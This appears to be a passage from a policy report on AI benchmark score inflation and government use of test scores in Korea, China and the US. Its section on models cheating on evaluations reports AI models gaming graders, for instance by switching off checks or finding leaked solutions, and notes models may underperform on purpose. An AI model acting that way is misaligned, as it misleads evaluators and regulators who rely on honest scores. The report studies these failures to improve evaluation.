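CAISI found a similar pattern in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. It reproduced two of the scores published by the developer, Z.ai, which had also rated the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a secret benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

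The gap may have been so much wider on the secret benchmark because GLM-5.2 was tuned for the public one. Or GLM-5.2 may be worse at rewriting a whole program, which is a different task from fixing a bug. A fairer test of score inflation would use new questions that require the same skill as the public ones.

### Leaked questions and benchmark-specific tuning

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers have entered a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls contamination "benchleaking" and reserves "benchmaxxing" for tuning that doesn't use the test questions. Contamination can be accidental, because developers train on vast amounts of internet text and many benchmarks are public.

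*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment on how much tuning can raise scores without leaked questions. The researchers trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Arena. Raising that share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It did little to improve performance on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses an AI judge, so the same training might not raise the win rate as much with human voters. One proposed remedy for this kind of advantage is tune-before-test, which gives every model the same preparation.

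Fresh questions can expose both problems. Researchers wrote GSM1k, a private counterpart to a public set of arithmetic problems, and several families of models did up to 13% worse on it, *NitiBench+* (2026) recounts. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site but none out of ten recent ones.

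If the new questions happen to be harder, lower scores on them could be mistaken for evidence of contamination. *CleanScore* (2026) addresses this by pairing each public question with independently written versions that need the same answer and the same reasoning. An auditor needs to know only which answers were right, so the developer doesn't have to reveal the model's inner workings. The method relies on an assumption about how well the versions match, and *CleanScore* reports how much the conclusion depends on that assumption.

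NitiBench+, a set of Thai legal questions, has one public part and one secret part. In tests, 13 existing models scored almost the same on both, so a large gap between a later model's two scores would be suspicious. The benchmark also has 672 questions in reserve in case the secret part leaks.

The most recent comparison, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), looks for leaks directly. The researchers gave four base models (models with only their initial training) a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue the text. Some produced other test questions and answers that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with their solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Many other developers build on such models and may inherit the leaks without knowing it.

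The researchers propose an adjusted score that marks every leaked question as wrong. A model with 96% of the questions leaked could score at most 4%, even if it could solve most of them unaided. The adjusted score is best read as the part of the result that the detected leaks can't explain. It could still be too high, since a model may have memorised an answer without reciting it in this test.

Some benchmarks become unusable within a couple of years. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and dropped it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites leaked questions and faulty tests. A government that wrote a benchmark into a five-year funding formula would probably have to replace the benchmark before the formula expired.

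Keeping questions secret has limits too. If a tester sends questions to a model running on the developer's computers, the developer could record them and use them in later training. Truong and colleagues also warn that a company running a secret benchmark might favour its paying clients, and outsiders would struggle to notice. They recommend hiding the questions but publishing what the benchmark measures and the evidence that it measures this. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) identifies at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a secret test set addresses only one.

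### How the computing budget changes the score

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks depending on how much compute it may use, which evaluators usually set as a number of tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports 2026 tests of leading models under a wide range of token budgets. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. About 8% of the tasks in a hacking set were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens.

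A model with more compute can work for longer, check and correct its answers, or make more attempts. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of solving a task, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. Extra compute helps less when the model can't check whether its answer is right. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget.

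AISI also estimated the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the most capable models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a regulator refused a licence to any model that could reliably complete an eight-hour hacking task, the same model would pass with the smaller token budget and fail with the larger one. Its developer could accurately quote the 2-hour figure when applying for the licence and the 14-hour figure when seeking a security research grant.

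Fixing one compute budget for everyone would prevent this choice, but the scores could still be misleading. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute, so a low budget hides more of their ability. It recommends reporting how scores change with the budget and checking whether a score has stopped rising before treating it as the model's limit.

This makes thorough testing expensive. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, running 100 tasks that each use their full budget would cost $2,500 if the budget is 2.5 million tokens per task and $50,000 if it is 50 million. A regulator could afford that for a few licence decisions, but probably not for every version of every model. Many published scores can't be compared with the results of such tests. *Benchmark Contamination* found that only 13% of the documents it examined reported how much compute or effort had gone into getting the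 best performance from the model. That percentage is rough, because independent reviewers often disagreed about how to classify the documents.

### Models that cheat on evaluations

A model can inflate its own score without any decision by its developer. Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, define evaluation cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluation is meant to measure and how it works in practice. They describe two kinds:

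- *Solution contamination.* The model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the internet for a walkthrough or looking up a later version of the code in which someone has already fixed the bug.
- *Grader gaming.* The model satisfies the automatic marking system without doing the task properly, for example by switching off the checks that its code would fail.

A search of CAISI's records of past evaluations found successful solutions that relied on cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, solution contamination accounted for at least 0.1% of runs and grader gaming for at least 0.2%. The figure was at least 4.8% on an internal hacking benchmark, where models were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw but some got credit for crashing the server with a generic attack.

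A rate of 0.3% is one or two tasks out of 500, which is less than the ordinary noise in the score. A rate of 4.8% would be 24 tasks, enough to lift a model over a pass mark. A single flaw in the set-up can have a much larger effect. In one test of the coding model IQuest-Coder, the files given to the model included later versions of the code, so it could read the solutions. It beat much larger models before a developer outside the company noticed the flaw, as The Decoder reports.

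Repeating an evaluation may not reveal this kind of score inflation, because an independent tester who uses the same flawed set-up could get the same inflated score. The developer's report would then count as honest. Hamin and Edelman recommend reading the records of what models did during the test, using AI tools to help search them. They also suggest closing known loopholes and telling models clearly what is forbidden.

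*Declare and Justify* warns that models may also score lower on a test than they could. A regulator deciding on a licence could then mistake a model's failure for proof that it lacks a dangerous ability.

### Few scored forecasts from developers

There is far less evidence about whether developers can accurately forecast their own models' results. In 2024, *Declare and Justify* stated that track records for forecasts based on evaluations did not exist. OpenAI says that forecasting progress in certain abilities is part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. But to calculate a Brier score, a government would need dated probabilities recorded before each test, along with the results, and public records of this kind appear to be scarce.

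A forecast-based scheme would most need a record of developers' forecasts and their outcomes. Without one, nobody can tell how accurate the forecasts are when little depends on them, or whether their accuracy changes once funding depends on them. A useful record would include every forecast, even those about models the developer later abandoned, since otherwise a developer could publish only its successes.

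A developer's forecasting record would take time to build. Suppose the events to which a developer gives an 80% chance actually happen 60% of the time. An outsider would need about 35 independent forecasts to have a good chance of noticing, and forecasts about the same model are not independent. The developer would also have to specify the model version, scaffold and token budget in advance. Otherwise, it could run the test under several conditions and report the result closest to its forecast.

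## Governments that already allocate compute or permission by AI test scores

South Korea uses benchmark scores to help decide which AI developers receive government chips, and China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to meet set test results. American officials have made developers hold back models but have not published a score that a model must reach. The Korean programme is the most fully documented, because a losing team demanded its scores and the ministry then published every team's.

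### Korea's first cut

In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a competition to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that others can adapt. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry selected five teams and planned to narrow them to two in stages, supporting the remaining teams with chips.

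The ministry made its first cut in January 2026, eliminating the teams led by NC AI and Naver Cloud. Each team could earn up to 40 points on benchmarks, 35 from a panel of ten outside experts and 25 from 49 experienced AI users, including start-up founders. LG AI Research finished first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

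Naver Cloud was eliminated for breaking a rule, regardless of its score. Teams had to train their models from scratch, starting with fresh weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Naver had used open-source components to process video and audio. The components' licences allowed this, but the ministry found that Naver had not reset the weights and retrained them on its own data.

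Benchmarks measure what a model can do but can't show who trained its parts, so the experts had to check compliance with that rule by reading technical reports and training logs. If the ministry had relied on benchmarks alone, the cheapest way to get a high score might have been to adapt a strong foreign model, which would have defeated the purpose of the programme.

The ministry had meant to keep four teams but had only three left, so it opened an extra place to the two eliminated teams, earlier applicants and other qualified companies. Naver declined to compete, and the start-up Motif Technologies won the place. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that the change of rules drew criticism. The change also weakened the threat of elimination, because a team that fails can hope for another chance.

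### How the team with the best benchmark score lost

In August 2026 the ministry cut one of the four remaining teams. Benchmarks were again worth 40 points, expert evaluation 35 and user evaluation 25. Of the benchmark points, 15 now came from a test by a state agency, the National Information Society Agency (NIA), and 25 from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis, a private company in San Francisco, produces the index, which at the time combined nine evaluations into one score out of 100.

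Motif led that index by 10 points but finished last overall. The table combines the index scores with the marks reported in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026).

| Team | Outside index (out of 100) | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
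| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The ministry seems to have multiplied each index score by 0.25. *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026) gives Motif's unrounded score as 47.4, which becomes 11.85, and the ministry gave it 11.9. LG's 31 becomes about 7.8. Motif's 16-point lead on the index was therefore worth about 4 points in the competition. Motif scored 4.0 points more than LG, the last team to survive, on benchmarks, but 2.4 fewer with the experts and 4.8 fewer with the users, which left it 3.2 behind.

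A different conversion would have changed the result. If the ministry had given the top model all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have received 25 and LG about 16.5. With every other mark unchanged, Motif would have finished third with 78.9 points, and LG would have been eliminated with 77.7.

That conversion has its own problems, since each team's marks would depend on who else had entered. But under the ministry's version, no existing model could have come close to the full 25 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the same index in early September and would have earned about 15. An index with a nominal weight of 25 can therefore have much less influence than the rules suggest.

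The same is true of the other categories, because a category affects the ranking only as far as it separates the teams. The users' scores carried the fewest points, 25, but produced the largest gap between the best and worst teams, at 5.0. The benchmarks, worth 40 points, produced a gap of 4.0, and the experts' scores, worth 35, produced a gap of 2.4.

#### Who the users were

AI professionals awarded 15 of the users' 25 points and members of the public awarded 10. About 1,400 people applied to join the public panel and 185 took part, according to a ministry briefing reproduced by 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said at the briefing that the public's marks had not affected who was eliminated. Figures published later support this, since without those marks Motif would have had 60.1 points and LG 61.4.

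The users knew whose models they were judging. *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry considered blind testing pointless because users can tell from a few prompts which model is answering. An unnamed member of one competing team said it was hard to rule out that brand recognition had an effect. LG and SK Telecom are much better known in Korea than Motif. But Upstage is also a start-up, and it scored only 0.8 points below LG with the users, so brand recognition probably doesn't fully explain the scores.

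#### What the last few points were worth

The ministry valued six months of chip support at about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) for each surviving team, or 120 billion won for all three. It planned to provide about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

SK Telecom scored 1.6 points higher than LG but got no extra chips, while LG's 3.2-point lead over Motif was worth $30 million. This kind of jump in reward encouraged gaming in schools.

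### Whether tuning inflated Motif's score

The dispute over Motif's score centres on AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak areas on benchmarks and sells data and training methods to improve them. In July 2026 it approached teams in the competition and offered to raise their scores on particular benchmarks, according to industry sources cited in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"* (서, 2026).

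AfterQuery later announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif's model (서, 2026, *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"*). It advertised the model's results on four benchmarks. Two were in the index at the time, and a third had been in an earlier version.

Motif's chief executive denied that the company had bought the data to raise its scores. He said a model needs practice on many kinds of task before people can use it for general work, and that its scores rise because it has become better at those tasks. His explanation could be true even if the data closely resembled the benchmarks, since the same training can improve a model's ability and also inflate its score.

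The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company reported no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (learning the test's particular examples instead of the general skill), and the ministry disregarded the allegation in its marking. The finding is fair evidence against the crudest form of cheating but weaker evidence against tuning, because Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers and not the data its developer used. A model that had practised thousands of similar tasks might show no sign of having memorised any of them.

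The rest of Motif's results are also hard to interpret. Motif came first on the outside index but last on the state agency's benchmark, a pattern that tuning a model to the index could produce. But its 12.7 points out of 15 on the agency's benchmark were close to SK Telecom's top score of 13.4. *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이, 2026), a column by an adjunct professor at Gachon University, also notes that the outside index tests only English text. A model could therefore do well on it and less well in Korean without any tuning. Both tests counted towards the score, so neither could serve as an audit test.

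LG's results changed even more. It led the benchmark category in January with 33.6 points out of 40 but came last on the index in August, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두*. By then the ministry had replaced most of the tests and all the teams had submitted new models, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from the change of tests. Still, the fall suggests that the choice of benchmarks can matter as much as their weight.

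### Motif's objection

Motif first accepted its elimination, then filed an objection. It asked for detailed marks, the method for converting index scores and the reasons behind the experts' judgements, and said it did not want to return to the competition. On 27 August, the day Motif made the objection public, the ministry released every team's marks with the other teams' agreement. The ministry also said it had settled the criteria with the teams beforehand and that none had objected to the final version.

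The ministry's review looked mainly for procedural unfairness, so Motif had little chance of reopening the experts' or users' judgements. The agency running the evaluation dismissed the objection on 10 September. According to 김 (2026), in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*, the agency's notice gave no reasons, but the ministry promised to explain them to Motif separately.

The Gachon column defends the result, arguing that the ministry was right to shrink a 16-point gap on the index because nobody knows exactly what such a gap means. But the published marks match a simple multiplication by 0.25, with no adjustment for uncertainty. More convincingly, the column argues that if a government chose its national model by this index alone, every team would soon be working to climb an American company's leaderboard. It suggests giving such an index 20% to 30% of the marks. It also criticises the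 expert review, because ten people's written opinions controlled 35 points and nobody else could reproduce their reasoning. British universities face a similar trade-off between expert panels and numerical measures.

The ministry had also tied public money to a measure it did not control. On 4 September, less than three weeks after the August result, Artificial Analysis raised the share of private tests in its index from 20% to 40%. GPT-6 Astra, which had ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the day before, moved up to second place. George Cameron, a co-founder of the company, told 장 (2026), in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*, that the change was part of regular updates and had nothing to do with Motif. More private tests should make it harder to tune models to the index. But the same change a month earlier could have altered the Korean teams' marks without any decision by the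 ministry.

### Korea rethinks the competition

On 27 August, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned whether rules written a year and a half earlier still suited a field that changes every three to six months. For the third stage, the ministry plans a "moving target", agreeing new goals and tests with the teams as the technology changes, according to *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (서, 2026).

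Changing the tests makes tuning harder, because teams can't spend a year preparing for a known one. But it also gives officials more freedom to favour a team, and teams a chance to lobby for tests that suit them. Staff at two of the surviving companies have already suggested changing the weights, and one wants benchmarks to count for less. They may be right, but all three survivors scored well below Motif on the index, so they have an interest in reducing its influence.

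Outside experts cited in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) would rather make the other marks more precise. They propose using several benchmarks and replacing general impressions of usability with measurements such as response time, running cost and success in trials at real workplaces. One recommends recording exactly which model version and software the users tried, because a good interface can make a mediocre model seem better. South Korea's parliamentary research service wants the programme judged partly by actual use and market share, but there is little reliable data on how much companies use Korean models.

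By October the government had decided not to rely on the competition for its most ambitious goal. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that it plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from 2027 in a separate project to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models, including 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 advanced chips. The government would take a share in the venture instead of simply giving support, and the companies would have to match its money. They would then have a reason to care whether the model succeeds after the evaluation, because they would lose their own investment if it failed.

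Officials would still choose companies for the new project through applications and an evaluation, so the problem of scoring them would remain. Ryu acknowledged that the existing competition had stigmatized the companies it eliminated. A public score can therefore affect a company's standing with customers and investors as well as its supply of chips, which puts more than $30 million at stake.

The original competition continues. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. Officials had earlier aimed for the end of 2026.

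### China's content tests

In China, companies register generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a national standard that supports this process and took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, copyright infringement and, for services such as medical advice, serious factual errors. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025), reported that the government fears chatbots could lead people to question Communist Party rule. Many of these tests therefore measure political compliance as well as safety in the usual sense.

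A company builds three banks of questions and should update them at least once a month. The first has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. Testers then put randomly drawn questions to the model and compare the results with fixed pass marks.

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
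|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 questions | at least 90% |
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% |

Together, the last two tests limit both kinds of error, as researchers recommended for tornado warnings. The third bank must include questions about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a model can't pass by avoiding these subjects altogether.

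A model that falls short of a pass mark can still pass by luck. One that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse would reach the 95% pass mark on a random sample of 300 about one time in ten. If its developer could test five samples and submit the best, the model would have about a 40% chance of passing.

#### Training on the test questions

The standard suggests that companies keep a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to "optimize the model", and then test the model again. This is one of several measures a company may choose, and it makes sense as safety work. If a chatbot explains how to defame someone, its developer should train it not to, and the question it failed is an obvious place to start.

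It is a much less reliable measure of safety. The standard names this training bank separately from the banks used for the final tests, but its instructions for building and using the banks do not require them to contain different questions. A company could therefore train its model on questions it later draws for the test. Suppose a model answers 80% of new questions safely, but 98% of those it has trained on. If two-thirds of the test questions come from its training, it will score 92% and pass, although it would fail on entirely new questions. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones and the company tests the model before training on them.

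Outsiders have few ways to check for this. The standard's transparency rules require a company to explain a service's limitations, but not to publish its test results. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and other AI developers also helped draft the standard. Their knowledge probably made the tests more practical, but they had an interest in tests they could pass.

Test scores have a more formal role here than in Korea, because a service that misses any of the required rates doesn't comply with that part of the standard. Companies also have to meet requirements on training data, staff, complaints and record-keeping. The standard supports the registration process, but passing scores don't guarantee registration. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the document, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when competition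 is fierce and companies update their models quickly.

### American release limits without a public pass mark

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. In August the White House finalised tests of models' hacking abilities under a voluntary framework.

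Officials had already shown they could stop a release by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

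Evaluations may have influenced these decisions, but the public record does not include a score that would have let Anthropic keep its models on sale. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Based on what is known, officials decided access at their own discretion, and nobody outside can tell how much weight they gave to test results.

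A secret standard is harder to tune for than a published one. But a developer that doesn't know which result would lead to a ban has a reason to withhold any alarming result and to spend money on lobbying instead of safety. It also can't show that officials treated a rival more leniently. Korea's published marks at least let outsiders check the arithmetic and find the step that decided the result.

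### What so few decisions can show

None of these governments is known to have decided a developer's access on a benchmark score alone. Korea's two elimination rounds come closest to a test of funding by score. The team with the best benchmark marks finished first overall in January but was eliminated in August.

Korea has assessed only nine entries in two rounds, with different tests each time and no comparable group of developers outside the competition. The two rounds show that a conversion formula can change who receives compute, and that a company selling benchmark improvements will look for customers among the contestants. The evidence is too limited to show whether the competition led teams to tune their models more than commercial pressure already would have.

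The Korean case also provides little evidence about honest reporting, because Artificial Analysis ran the index tests itself and the teams could not misreport those scores. The Korean rules reward high scores for ability and the Chinese rules reward high scores for safe behaviour, but neither set of rules rewards accurate forecasts. Developers have the most to gain from making a model look weak when a government restricts dangerous abilities, as the United States did in June, but that case has the least public data.

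The third stage in Korea could provide better evidence at little cost. The ministry could give the three remaining models a private test that doesn't count towards their marks, once before it announces the new scoring rules and again after the teams have prepared for them. If the scores that count rose much faster than the private ones, the ministry would have its first direct estimate of score inflation.
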